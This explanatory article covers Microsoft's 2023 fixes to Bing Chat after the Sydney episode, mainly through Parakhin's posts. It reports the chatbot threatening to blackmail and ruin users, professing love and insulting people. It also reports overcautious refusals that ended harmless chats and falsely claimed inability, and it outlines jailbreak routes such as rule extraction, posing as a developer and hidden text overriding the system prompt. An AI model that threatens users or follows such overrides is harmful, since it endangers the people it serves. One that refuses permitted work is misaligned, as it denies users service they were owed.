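# Mikhail Parakhin on the fixes Microsoft made to Bing Chat after the Sydney episode

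## Bing Chat, Sydney and Parakhin's explanation of what went wrong

Bing Chat is a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023 and later renamed Copilot. Users asked it questions in ordinary language, and it searched the web, summarised what it found and carried on a conversation. "Sydney" was Microsoft's internal code name for it. In its first ten days, the chatbot sent some users insults, threats and declarations of love, often calling itself Sydney, and people soon used the name for this hostile or emotional persona as well. Microsoft responded with restrictions and fixes, which it adjusted over several months. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, explained them in public, mostly in Twitter replies of a sentence or two.

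Bing Chat runs on a large language model, a program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. The model learns this from an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet. Developers can then turn it into a usable assistant in several ways. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, such as model conversations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the developer places before every conversation. A company can rewrite it in an afternoon because it involves no training. Microsoft called its system prompt the metaprompt. The model came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft later identified it as GPT-4.

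### The first ten days

Microsoft (2023) opened Bing Chat as a limited desktop preview with a waiting list, and planned to extend it to millions of people within weeks. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*, an early user named Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, got the chatbot to print what appeared to be its rules and to say that Sydney was a code name it was not allowed to reveal. He posted a screenshot on Twitter. Five days later he asked Bing Chat what it knew about him. It listed his public details correctly, then called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and ended with a smiley. Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, recorded his screen while the chatbot wrote that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, and then the messages disappeared.

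The incident that reached the most people was a two-hour conversation on the evening of 14 February with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. Roose (2023) published the whole transcript in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. Bing Chat declined to give its code name or operating instructions when he began by asking for them. He then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of themselves that a person represses, and asked the chatbot to describe its own as freely as it could. It listed several wishes, including to be free of its rules and to be alive. About an hour in, it wrote that it was Sydney and that it was in love with him. It kept returning to the subject of love for most of the second hour, whatever he tried. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, it gave sensible advice with links, then wrote about love again.

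Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he did not know why the chatbot had done this. He thought the length and range of the conversation might have contributed, and said the company might try limiting how long chats could run.

Microsoft gave its first general account on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week of testing. The company traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions and offered two causes. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes picked up the tone of the person writing to it. Microsoft thought most users would never run into this. The Associated Press's experience cast doubt on the figure of 15. Its report, reproduced in the blog entry *Microsoft looks to tame the nasty side of its Bing*, describes Bing Chat turning defensive after just a handful of questions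 about its past mistakes. In a longer conversation, it compared the agency's reporter to Hitler. On 17 February, Microsoft capped the length of conversations.

### Parakhin and the record of his posts

Parakhin's title was CEO of Advertising and Web Services at Microsoft. He had earlier spent five years as chief technology officer of Yandex, the Russian search company, according to the LinkedIn profile that the programmer Simon Willison consulted for *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023). He ran Bing until March 2024, when Microsoft put Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, in charge of its consumer AI work and asked Parakhin to report to him. A week later Parakhin gave up both Bing and advertising, according to Search Engine Land's *Mikhail Parakhin, head of Microsoft Bing Search and Microsoft Advertising steps down*. In May he confirmed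 on X (formerly Twitter) that he no longer worked on Copilot. Search Engine Roundtable's *Mikhail Parakhin No Longer Working On Copilot At Microsoft* (2024) says his frequent posts are missed.

Those posts came from an account with no picture and no profile text. Willison first inferred from the account's conversations that it was Parakhin's, and later added a note confirming this. Gwern Branwen, a writer and researcher, copied many of the posts into a compilation on the forum LessWrong, the main place where they survive together. Others survive in Willison's blog and in the trade press that follows search engines. Many of the posts have no date, and many have lost the question they answered, which makes very short answers hard to interpret. The most important post, on the cause of the hostile replies, has no exact date, but it was written by 24 February 2023, when Willison quoted it as part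 of a conversation about new Bing features.

### Losing track of who is speaking

In that post, Parakhin described a line of attack his team had missed. A user writes very rude or strange things for several turns. The model mixes up who said what, and then "it starts predicting what user would say next instead of replying".

The way the model produces replies helps explain this. In another post that Willison quotes, about why chatbots make things up, Parakhin described it as producing "the highest probability continuation of the string". The string consists of the system prompt, the conversation so far and any web search results, joined into one long text. It resembles the script of a play, with labels marking which speeches belong to the user and which to the bot. To get a reply, the software around the model has it continue the script from the point where the bot's next speech should start,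 then shows the user the result.

The model always predicts text, and its prediction is a reply only as long as the model treats the next turn as the bot's.

In an invented example, a user asks when the local library closes, and the bot answers eight o'clock. The user replies that it closes at six and calls the bot a liar. The bot apologises and corrects the time, but the user asks why anyone should believe a word it writes. The bot apologises again, the user calls it pathetic, and they go on like this for several rounds. The transcript now consists largely of accusations, and it is the bot's turn. If the speaker labels influence the prediction enough, the most likely continuation is another apology or an offer to check the library's website. If their influence is weak, there is no firm indication of whose turn it is, and the most likely next line is another accusation, such as "You have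 lied to me from the start, and I am tired of you." That is a rather good guess at what the user was about to write, but it appears on the screen as Bing Chat's answer.

Parakhin's explanation ended there, but the same reasoning suggests that one slip makes the next more likely. The accusation is now in the script as something the bot said, and a program that continues scripts tends to keep its characters consistent. Clearing the conversation deletes the accusation, so a limit on conversation length could serve as a stopgap.

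Parakhin's diagnosis overlaps with Microsoft's post of 15 February but differs from it. A model that copies the user's tone can still reply as the bot, only rudely, while a model that no longer distinguishes the speakers writes the user's part. A screenshot of an angry reply will rarely show which of the two happened.

Parakhin's diagnosis best fits long, ill-tempered exchanges. It fits von Hagen's case poorly because, by TIME's account, the chatbot threatened him after he simply asked what it knew about him. It doesn't fit Roose's well either, because he was polite throughout and kept insisting that he was happily married, so a prediction of his next line was unlikely to be a declaration of love. Scott's remark to Roose, that a model drifts further from reality the further one leads it "down a hallucinatory path", fits that conversation better. Parakhin wrote of "one vector of attack", which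 leaves open the possibility of others.

### The tagging repair

On 18 February Parakhin announced major improvements for the following Thursday. When asked what they were, he named two, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2023). One was a larger context size, which would let the model take in more text at once and which he expected to reduce errors in summaries. The other was a new "response tagging system" to make Bing Chat less confused in longer conversations, a direct remedy if the model could not reliably tell the speakers apart.

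The tagging system arrived about a day late. On 24 February, Parakhin told users to expect "significant Bing Chat interaction improvements", in posts included in Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). When someone asked what the tagging did, he answered that it "allows the model to disambiguate between different parts of the context", as quoted in gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023). According to gHacks, these parts included the prompt, the user's messages and the search results, so the fix went beyond separating two speakers. Mistaking a web page for a user's message is a related problem.

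gHacks described the older version as having no tagging. Parakhin's own wording, a "new" tagging system, is compatible with either no labels before or weaker ones, and he did not publish the format of either version. He did explain what the tagging was for. It was a precondition for the next revision of the system prompt, "Prompt v96", which would change the chatbot's tone of voice and relax some constraints, and that revision was in turn a precondition for longer conversations.

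There is little evidence that tagging worked. The gHacks headline is based on Parakhin's word, with no test or figures to support it. Users could not easily test the claim themselves that week, because the fault he had described took several turns of provocation to trigger and Microsoft was still limiting the length of conversations.

### A surprise after a year of trials

Parakhin maintained that the whole episode had caught his team unprepared. "Sydney was running in several markets for a year with no one complaining," he wrote on 19 February, and he added that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, gives the date. Asked which markets, he named mostly India and Indonesia. His team, he explained, had concentrated on accuracy, security and the standard concerns of responsible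 AI. That part is plausible. Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft vice president for search and AI, told the Associated Press that in November 2022 the technology was still not good enough for search, and the fault he described was wrong answers. (OpenAI, according to later press reports, had warned Microsoft before the launch.)

The claim of zero complaints was contradicted about a day later. On 20 February Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, linked to a thread with that title on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, a week before the release of ChatGPT. A user in India, posting as Deepa Gupta, reported that the chatbot had turned rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it answered that nobody would listen and that "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, could not independently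 confirm that the replies were genuine, but noted that they closely resembled those that Roose and others received. Microsoft declined to comment on the exchange but confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing.

Gupta's thread also best illustrates Parakhin's diagnosis in public. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* points out that Gupta's own messages became more aggressive as the exchange went on, and included swearing. Parakhin described nearly the same pattern three months later, in which a user makes rude statements over several turns and the bot starts to sound like an angry user. If someone on the Bing team had read the thread in November, they would have had a test case for the problem.

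A second user had written in the forum that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service agent did not understand the complaint and asked whether it concerned Bing. Willison guessed that the thread was so confusing that nobody passed it to their superiors. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Matsakis was willing to excuse executives for overlooking a few forum posts, but argued that they should still have expected trouble because chatbots were known to go wrong when provoked. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn its own Twitter bot, Tay, within a day of its launch because it was posting racist and sexist messages.

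A quiet year is also hard to count as evidence because, for much of the trial period, people were testing a different system. Warren reports in *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot 'Sydney' for years* that Sydney had been answering some Bing users since late 2020, that OpenAI shared its new model with Microsoft only in the summer of 2022, and that the earlier versions had "far less personality" until late that year. Parakhin wrote that the system developed through gradual iterations and that the first version ran on Turing-Megatron, a model Microsoft had built with the chipmaker Nvidia. Good behaviour from that version would have been weak evidence about its successor. On Warren's dates, the months that mattered were the last few before the launch, which is when Gupta complained.

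In an April 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Parakhin, who by then worked at the e-commerce company Shopify, recalled that the first Indian users had thought Sydney was a prank in which people typed the answers, and that some had complained the chatbot was "gaslighting" them. He placed this in the Turing-Megatron period. If his memory is right, complaints about the chatbot's manner began before Gupta's, and the 2023 claim of "zero negative feedback" was less accurate than anyone could show at the time. He was recalling events from several years earlier in answer to a request for anecdotes, so the timing may be wrong.

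He also said that his team had put a great deal of work into shaping the personality, drawing on his experience with Alice, Yandex's digital assistant. They had aimed for a character that was polite but slightly on edge, because that "draws people in". This doesn't contradict the diagnosis of February 2023, since a model can lose track of who is speaking whatever character it has. But better labels would not remove the edge that Microsoft had added on purpose, and would do little for a case like von Hagen's, where a single ordinary question brought it out.

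## The caps on conversation length and how they were loosened

Bing Chat launched with no limit on turns per session or per day, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. In its post of 15 February, Microsoft thanked its testers and mentioned a few two-hour sessions. It proposed only one remedy for confusion in long sessions, a tool that would let users refresh the context when they chose.

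Two days later Microsoft made the refresh compulsory. From Friday 17 February it limited each user to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. It defined a turn as a user's question and Bing Chat's reply. *Microsoft's Bing AI Chatbot Is Now Limited To 50 Turns Per Day* quotes the message that the magazine PCMag received after the fifth turn: "I've reached my limit, will you hit 'New topic,' please?" The user then had to click a broom icon beside the search box to clear the conversation. Bing Chat answered nothing more until they did, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*. For the first week, ordinary Bing searches also counted toward the daily limit.

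### What clearing the conversation does

Clearing the conversation works because the model's only memory of earlier turns is the text the software sends it for each reply. The broom button removes old insults from that text, along with any confusion about who wrote them.

Length probably also matters because the system prompt stays the same size while the conversation grows. Late in a long session, Microsoft's instructions are a small part of the text that the model is continuing, and most of the rest is the user's messages and the bot's own earlier replies. In *The new Bing* (April 2023), Microsoft called the resulting problem "conversational drift", meaning replies that become repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone. It was still giving drift as the reason for the session cap at that time.

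Clearing the conversation also removes useful text. Someone planning a trip might spend four turns settling the dates, the budget and the fact that one traveller uses a wheelchair, then get a list of hotels on the fifth and last. To ask which of those hotels has parking, they would have to explain everything again or paste in a summary, if they had kept one. MSPoweruser's *ChatGPT-powered Bing now has conversation length limit* objected that the restriction seemed to remove one of the chatbot's defining features, long casual conversations in which it remembered the details.

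Microsoft introduced both caps together as a remedy for confusion, but drift does not explain the daily cap. If the software clears the context after every session, a user's eleventh session of the day starts as clean as the first. A daily cap can only reduce the number of chances for something to go wrong, or save computing power. Parakhin's later remarks about the daily cap concerned load and automated use.

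### The figures behind the cap

Microsoft justified the cap with its own data, which showed that the "vast majority" of users found the answers they were looking for within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

The first finding covers people who came with a question and got an answer, which is what a search company would measure. It leaves out people who wanted help with a long piece of writing or who enjoyed talking to Bing Chat. The second finding concerns conversations much longer than the limit it was meant to justify. If a message is one side's contribution, 50 messages make 25 turns, five times the new session cap. If Microsoft counted only the user's messages, they make 50 turns. The cap also cut off conversations that would have run 6 to 24 turns, and Microsoft did not publish what share of conversations those were.

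The longest 1% of conversations can also account for much more than 1% of use. In an invented example, if 99 conversations run to 3 turns each and one runs to 25, the long one accounts for about 8% of all turns. Some gap like this is inevitable when a few conversations are much longer than the rest.

The data did have one strength in that Microsoft had collected at least some of it while there was no cap on conversation length.

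### "Just the fastest"

Parakhin defended the cap more modestly than Microsoft did officially. Asked about limiting conversations to 10 to 15 messages, he replied, "Not the best way - just the fastest." He said his team had only recently discovered the drift in long conversations because most conversations lasted 1 to 3 turns.

He may not have been talking about 5/50. Five turns make 10 messages, and the six turns that Microsoft allowed from 21 February make 12, so the questioner may have been describing either cap loosely. They may also have meant the 15 questions that Microsoft had named as the point where trouble began, or an earlier, unannounced limit. MSPoweruser described screenshots, posted by Roose that week, in which Bing Chat prompted him to start a new topic, but gave no number of turns.

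The cap probably was the fastest fix, since it needed only a counter in the software around the model. Microsoft had one running three days after Roose's conversation, while the new tagging system took another week.

The claim that drift was a recent discovery is only partly convincing. Microsoft made the same argument in *The new Bing and Edge*, the 21 February post that announced the first loosening. It wrote that long and intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing", and that finding them was the reason for testing in the open. If nearly everyone stops after three turns, ordinary usage records will contain few long conversations. But Microsoft also had red teams, whose job is to make a system misbehave before the public does, and according to its April document they tested Bing Chat in numerous rounds before the preview. A red team could have held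 a two-hour conversation even if ordinary users rarely did. By April Microsoft was also simulating conversations with a program in the role of the user, which would make long tests much easier to run.

### Pressure for longer sessions

The cap was unpopular. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* mentions a backlash on social media, and Microsoft acknowledged on 21 February that many testers wanted longer chats back. When 64 people had voted in a poll Parakhin ran on Twitter, 94% of them (about 60 people) wanted more than 6 turns per session and 60 per day.

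People who follow the head of Bing on Twitter are probably among its heaviest users, and voting for a higher limit had no downside for them. The result also didn't show whether they minded the session cap or the daily one. Still, it is compatible with Microsoft's figures, because a person whose conversations nearly always end by the third turn may care a great deal about the rare one that runs longer.

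Parakhin cited limited computing capacity as the reason for not simply raising the cap. In a long session people change the subject, and the old subject stays in the text sent to the model, where it can mislead the next reply. To catch this automatically, the software would have to make an extra call to a model to check whether the new message was still on the same topic. The extra calls would use up capacity, so Microsoft could admit fewer people from the waiting list, which more than a million people had joined in the first 48 hours, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits* (2023). A short session cap avoided the extra call because users had to clear the old text themselves.

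The constraint was less strict than this suggests, since Microsoft apparently raised the session cap from 6 to 30 without automatic topic detection. In September 2023, with the cap at 30, Parakhin was still describing topic detection as something Microsoft could add.

### From 5/50 to 30/300

Parakhin signalled the first loosening almost at once. Asked about higher limits around 18 February, he answered that they would follow naturally if Bing became less confused in long conversations. He added that "we hope to relax a bit even faster", in a reply collected in OnMSFT's *Major quality improvement coming to the new Bing this week* (2023). The dates below are those of the announcements, most of which survive as Twitter posts reproduced by Neowin and other technology sites.

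| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft, on the Bing blog |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Microsoft, on the Bing blog |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Mikhail Parakhin |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | Mikhail Parakhin |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 | Mikhail Parakhin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Yusuf Mehdi, consumer chief marketing officer |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | Yusuf Mehdi |
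| 26 March | 20 | 200 | Michael Schechter, a Bing vice president, as a weekend test |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Jordi Ribas, head of engineering and product for Bing |

Press accounts differ on some of these numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* gives the first daily limit as 50 sessions of five turns, which would have been 250 turns, five times the real allowance. Huculak (2023), in *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, repeats the mistake through the last step, giving 200 sessions of 20 turns, or 4,000 turns a day. Microsoft's own phrase "60 total chats per day" made this mistake easy. The release notes quoted in Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* go straight from 6 to 10, but Parakhin confirmed the step to 8 at the time.

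The early increases are little evidence of whether the chatbot had improved. The rise to 6 turns a session and 60 a day came three days before the new tagging system, so the tagging cannot have been the reason. The rise to 100 a day coincided with the tagging, but it changed only the daily cap, which did not affect drift. Parakhin had made a further rise in the session cap conditional on the next version of the system prompt, and the session cap stayed at 6 until March. That month Microsoft added a turn counter with coloured lights under each reply, because it admitted that users found it hard to tell when they would have to start again.

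The session cap then went from 6 to 15 in about ten days, despite falling back from 8 to 6 on 6 March. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023) reproduces a post in which Parakhin called the drop a regression, meaning an accidental return to old behaviour. In the same post he mentioned the new daily limit of 120 and wrote that things were "holding up fine". Mehdi, quoted in Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023), credited "steady progress with quality of experience". gHacks took the move to 8 as a sign that the tagging worked. That is a fair inference about what Microsoft believed, but neither executive published a measurement, and "holding up" could as easily refer to the servers. gHacks reported slowdowns and error messages that same week.

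On 13 March, Microsoft raised the session cap to 15 turns, the length at which it had originally said the problems occurred, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat daily turn limits expand to 150* (2023). The next increase was the first to exceed that length, and Microsoft was visibly more careful. "We're testing 20/200 this weekend to see how things go," Schechter wrote, in a post reproduced in OnMSFT's *Microsoft tests Bing Chat's daily chat turn limit at 200* (2023). Microsoft later made the new limit permanent, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023), and then did not change it for more than two months.

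The June increase also applied to old conversations, so a user who had reached the 20-turn limit could go back and continue, according to Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes*. In February, Microsoft had insisted on clearing the context at the end of every session so that the model would not get confused. By June, it was willing to let the model continue a conversation that was already 20 turns long. This is stronger evidence of Microsoft's confidence than the higher limit, though it doesn't show that the confidence was justified.

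### "Nobody hits 30"

In September 2023 some users asked for 40 or 50 turns, for work such as research papers, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30 on Bing* (2023). Parakhin saw no need for more, writing on 22 September that "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously" (post given in full by Search Engine Roundtable, 2023). He said he did paper research all the time and never got close. He described the cap as by then "more of a bot throttling mechanism" and a reminder to start a new conversation when the topic changed. The software could detect the change automatically, but that would take an extra model call and make replies slower. In February he had said that such a call would also make the waiting list longer.

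This account omits drift, which was the reason for the cap in February and still the official reason in April. The reminder is loosely related to drift, since leftover text from an old topic can mislead the model, but that is a much milder problem than a chatbot that insults people. If Parakhin described Microsoft's view accurately, the company no longer considered a 30-turn conversation dangerous.

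The concern about bots predated the September post. On 4 March Parakhin had written of the daily limit that "you really only run out if you are scraping or something", according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023). Scraping means using a program to send questions and collect the answers in bulk. Scrapers did attack Bing's search results page around the start of April, and his team switched off the AI answers there for a while. This freed "A LOT of extra capacity", he wrote in reply to a question about Bing Chat's speed, in a post included in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Gets Hit By Robot Scrapers Too* (2023). The chatbot evidently shared computing power with the rest of the search engine. A daily cap is the natural defence against scraping. A session cap is weaker because a program can start a new topic as easily as a person can, although it does keep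 each request from carrying an ever longer conversation.

"Nobody" was wrong if taken literally, since the people asking for 40 turns presumably had some use for them, but it may well have been right as a rough statement about frequency. Usage data collected under a cap can't show how far people would have gone beyond it, but it can show how many conversations reach it. If hardly any got to 30 turns, the cap was rarely interrupting people.

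The fact that few people reached the limit doesn't show that few wanted longer conversations. Because a counter appeared under every reply, someone with a 40-turn task might have split it up or taken it to another chatbot, and neither choice would produce a conversation that reached 30 turns. Microsoft's February figure is also hard to reconcile with the claim. If about 1% of conversations ran to 25 turns or more when people were freer to continue, some of them must have passed 30. Many of those early users were trying out a novelty, or trying to break it, and may have lost interest by September. After seven months of caps, the others may also have learned to keep their conversations short.

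Microsoft could have found out which. It set seven session caps between February and June, and at each one it could have checked whether conversation lengths clustered at the limit and then increased when the limit rose. Parakhin published no such figures, and the only usage he described in any detail was his own.

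## The limits on talk about itself, and Parakhin's replies to complaints

On 17 February 2023, the day Microsoft introduced the turn caps, Bing Chat also stopped talking about itself. Microsoft had announced the caps on its blog. It introduced the new restriction quietly, and early users, many on Reddit, noticed it from the chatbot's behavior, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*.

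When the chatbot refused, it usually said "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation" and asked for patience because it was still learning. Tom's Hardware reported that it responded this way to "Who is Sydney?", "What is Bing Chat?" and "How are you?", so opening with a pleasantry could end the conversation.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about 'feelings'* describes how a reporter thanked Bing Chat for being cheerful on 22 February. It thanked her in return and displayed follow-up questions, including "How do you feel about being a search engine?" She clicked that question and got the stock refusal, so one part of the product was suggesting questions that another part would not allow. When she asked whether she had said something wrong, she got several blank replies.

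### How the restriction probably worked

Several mechanisms could produce this behaviour, and users saw only the combined result. The system prompt could include an instruction to decline certain subjects, in which case the model would write the refusal itself. A filter, a separate program that checks text, could block a question before it reached the model or a reply before it reached the user, and show a fixed sentence instead. The software could also close the session, leaving any further messages unanswered.

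*The new Bing*, Microsoft's April 2023 account of its approach to responsible AI, describes the system prompt and the filters in general terms. Classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories, checked search queries, users' messages and the chatbot's replies for harmful content. When a classifier flagged something, the system could withhold the reply, send the user to ordinary search results or divert them to a different topic.

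Diverting the user to a different topic is close to what people were seeing. However, Microsoft's examples of problem content were things like self-harm, violence, hateful speech and illegal activity. The list did not include questions about the chatbot's name or feelings, even when Microsoft (2024) repeated the passage almost word for word the following February. The company therefore confirmed that it had tools that could deflect such questions, but not that it used them to do so. When asked about the refusals in February 2023, a spokesperson told Bloomberg only that Microsoft had updated the service several times in response to feedback.

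In November 2023 someone asked Parakhin why Bing Chat felt smoother, and he answered that his team had "re-implemented Responsible AI control system, less buffering", according to Search Engine Roundtable (2023). Buffering presumably means holding text back while a separate system checks it. In February 2023 the check sometimes came too late, which would explain why Seth Lazar could record threats that appeared on his screen and then vanished.

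Users inferred the rest. Willison wrote of "aggressive filters" that cut the chatbot off when someone encouraged it to discuss its opinions or feelings. Other people got Bing Chat to print its system prompt again after the change, and found new rules telling it to end the conversation if it disagreed with the user, and to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. Microsoft had confirmed that an earlier leaked prompt was genuine, but a model asked for its instructions can make some up, and Parakhin said that the leaked versions left out major parts. Still, the new rules match what people saw. Parmar, the founder of the news site Windows Latest, found that Bing Chat tended to stop when he disagreed with it at length (Parmar, 2023).

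Microsoft probably used more than one mechanism. When Bloomberg's reporter asked whether she could call the chatbot Sydney, it replied "I'm sorry, but I have nothing to tell you about Sydney" and said goodbye. That reply is specific to her question, so the model most likely wrote it under instruction. Different outlets reported the stock refusal in identical words. A filter with a fixed sentence would explain that, although a system prompt can also dictate exact wording. The blank replies suggest that the software had closed the session, because a model told to continue a script nearly always produces some text.

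### "Lobotomized"

Some users complained that Microsoft had "lobotomized" Bing Chat, a word Ars Technica used in a headline. Futurism, which linked to that article, found the restrictions unsurprising because a search tool that talks about harming people is bad for business. In a comment on the Tom's Hardware report, a reader who had just got in from the waiting list called the chatbot boring and useless. The reader said they could not even have the conversations they had 30 years earlier with Dr. Sbaitso, a simple talking program.

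The complaint mixed up at least two problems. People missed the chatbot's personality, and they also found it worse at ordinary work. Parmar, who called it "dumbed down", gave an example of the second problem. Bing Chat used to write questionnaires in a format suitable for Google Forms, but after the changes it said it couldn't. Parmar thought Microsoft had switched the feature off, and asked Parakhin about it.

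Parakhin answered that it looked like "a side effect of concise responses" and was "definitely not on purpose". He promised to tell the team and add it as a test case. His explanation is believable, because a model told to keep its answers short is less likely to write a long form with 20 questions. If it declines, it still has to give some reason, and it can easily claim to lack the ability, whether or not that is true. So part of what users experienced as a lobotomy may have come from an instruction about length, unrelated to Sydney.

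No surviving reply from Parakhin appears to use the word "lobotomized". His posts about the restriction are the only evidence of what he thought of the complaint about personality.

### Jailbreaks and loopholes

Parakhin called the ban on Bing Chat discussing itself a "short-term mitigation". He said Microsoft would relax the ban once it had strengthened the protection against jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get a chatbot to break its rules.

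Parakhin did not explain how the chatbot's talk about itself relates to jailbreaks, but the February incidents suggest an answer. Marvin von Hagen started by getting the chatbot to reveal its rules. Someone who knows the exact wording of a rule can write a message designed to cancel it, for instance by posing as a developer with the authority to lift the ban on the name Sydney. Kevin Roose asked about a hidden self and got a list of forbidden wishes. Once those wishes are in the conversation, the model is continuing a story about a character who resents its rules, and such characters tend to break them eventually. Banning the whole subject blocks both routes, but it also blocks many harmless questions.

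The five-turn cap helped here too, because getting past the chatbot's safeguards had often taken a series of crafty messages, as Popular Science noted.

This reasoning is separate from Parakhin's diagnosis that the model lost track of who was speaking. If that confusion had been the only problem, better tagging would have been enough to let Bing Chat talk about itself again. But he made lifting the ban depend on jailbreak protection, which suggests his team saw a second problem that tagging would not solve.

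He was also disappointed in the users. Peter Yang, a product manager at the games company Roblox, had commented that the AI was meant to give answers but people wanted to feel connection. Parakhin seems to have been replying to this when he wrote that, "Instead of connection", people wanted to break things. Some did, but in its post of 15 February Microsoft had called "social entertainment" a market for the chatbot that it hadn't fully foreseen, and many of the people who complained about the restrictions did so because they had enjoyed the chatbot's company.

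Parakhin complained that closing loopholes distracted his team from making improvements. The broken questionnaires illustrate the work involved. A change made for one purpose had disabled something unrelated, an outside journalist found the problem, and the team then had to add a test to prevent a repeat. Every new restriction risks the same kind of breakage. His complaint fairly describes how engineers spend their time, but it treats protection against misuse as an interruption, even though Microsoft had just learned that this protection was part of the product.

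Asked about testing, Parakhin said that Microsoft had set the model to attack itself, but that the model was less inventive than users. In this kind of testing, one program plays a user who tries to provoke bad behaviour while the chatbot answers. *The new Bing* describes a related system. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, and a conversational agent used them to play the user. GPT-4 then labelled the transcripts according to guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those used by expert linguists. The company refined the guidelines until the model's labels largely agreed with human ones. It used the labels to calculate a score for how well Bing Chat avoided harmful content, and updated these measurements whenever it changed the product or the safeguards.

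A system like this can run variations of a known attack thousands of times and show whether a repair has made the attack less successful. But somebody has to think of the attack before writing the template. A large crowd of curious people will try things that no template covers, so Parakhin's remark is credible. It doesn't excuse missing the attack by rude users, though, because Deepa Gupta's forum thread already contained an example.

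Users kept finding jailbreaks long after February, so if the ban was meant to last until jailbreaks stopped working, it could not have been short-term. Cristiano Giardina built a website called "Bring Sydney Back", which used text in an invisible colour to override the system prompt. A year after the launch, other users got Copilot, the renamed Bing Chat, to write threats. Microsoft said these users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters.

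### Prompt v96 and its successors

Microsoft first loosened the limits through the system prompt. It had originally planned Prompt v96 for 23 February, but the prompt was not fully live until 28 February, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat AI v96 Live* (2023). Parakhin said the two main improvements were significantly fewer refusals to reply "for no apparent reason" and fewer hallucinations (made-up statements presented as fact).

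Before the release, Parakhin had promised a different tone of voice and relaxed constraints. Users would probably experience relaxed constraints as fewer refusals, so that part of the promise matches the later description, which no longer mentioned tone of voice. The phrase "for no apparent reason" covers only refusals that looked like mistakes. Microsoft had a reason for refusing to discuss Sydney, whatever users thought of it, and v96 left that restriction in place.

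To Willison, the mention of a numbered prompt seemed to confirm that plain-language instructions controlled much of the chatbot's behaviour. That would make the fix easy to change but also easy to get wrong. An instruction such as "do not discuss yourself" is imprecise, so whether it covers "How are you?" depends on how the model interprets it. A stricter instruction blocks more real attempts to make the chatbot discuss itself, but it also blocks more small talk.

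The mistaken refusals took months to reduce. In early April Parakhin announced Prompt v98, in a post quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Upgrade v98 Rolling Out Reducing Refusals & Disengagements* (2023). The update would first cut the number of times Bing Chat refused to create something, such as computer code, and then reduce "disengagement", his word for the chatbot ending a conversation. On 25 April he said that a further update had reduced the "most egregious category" of unexplained endings by more than three times. Search Engine Roundtable (2023), which reported his statement, asked him which category he meant but got no answer.

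That is one of the few figures he gave for any of the fixes, but it is hard to interpret without a starting rate. A threefold reduction could mean a drop from 3% of conversations to 1%, which would be obvious to an ordinary user, or from 0.3% to 0.1%, which would not. It does show that more than two months after the restrictions began, Bing Chat was still ending conversations for reasons that even the head of Bing considered poor.

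### The tone selector

The next change let users set the chatbot's behaviour to Creative, Balanced or Precise, using a switch Parakhin called the "tri-toggle". According to a post by Parakhin in TechRadar (2023), 90% of users had the switch by 1 March, and the remaining 10%, a control group, were due to get it that day. Microsoft described Precise answers as shorter and closer to search, Creative answers as longer and more descriptive, and Balanced answers as somewhere in between.

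Microsoft wrote on 15 February, two days before the ban, that it was considering a toggle between precision and creativity to suit the answer to the query. The switch therefore does not seem to have originated as a response to the people who wanted Sydney back.

When someone asked what the switch changed, Parakhin replied, "Multiple changes, including differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts, etc." (reproduced in OnMSFT, 2023). The three modes therefore used different models, each fine-tuned on its own examples, rather than one model with three sets of instructions. With RLHF, the people judging replies could reward one model for keeping to its sources and another for lively writing. Parakhin did not publish the examples or the judging standards, so it is unknown how much the models differed.

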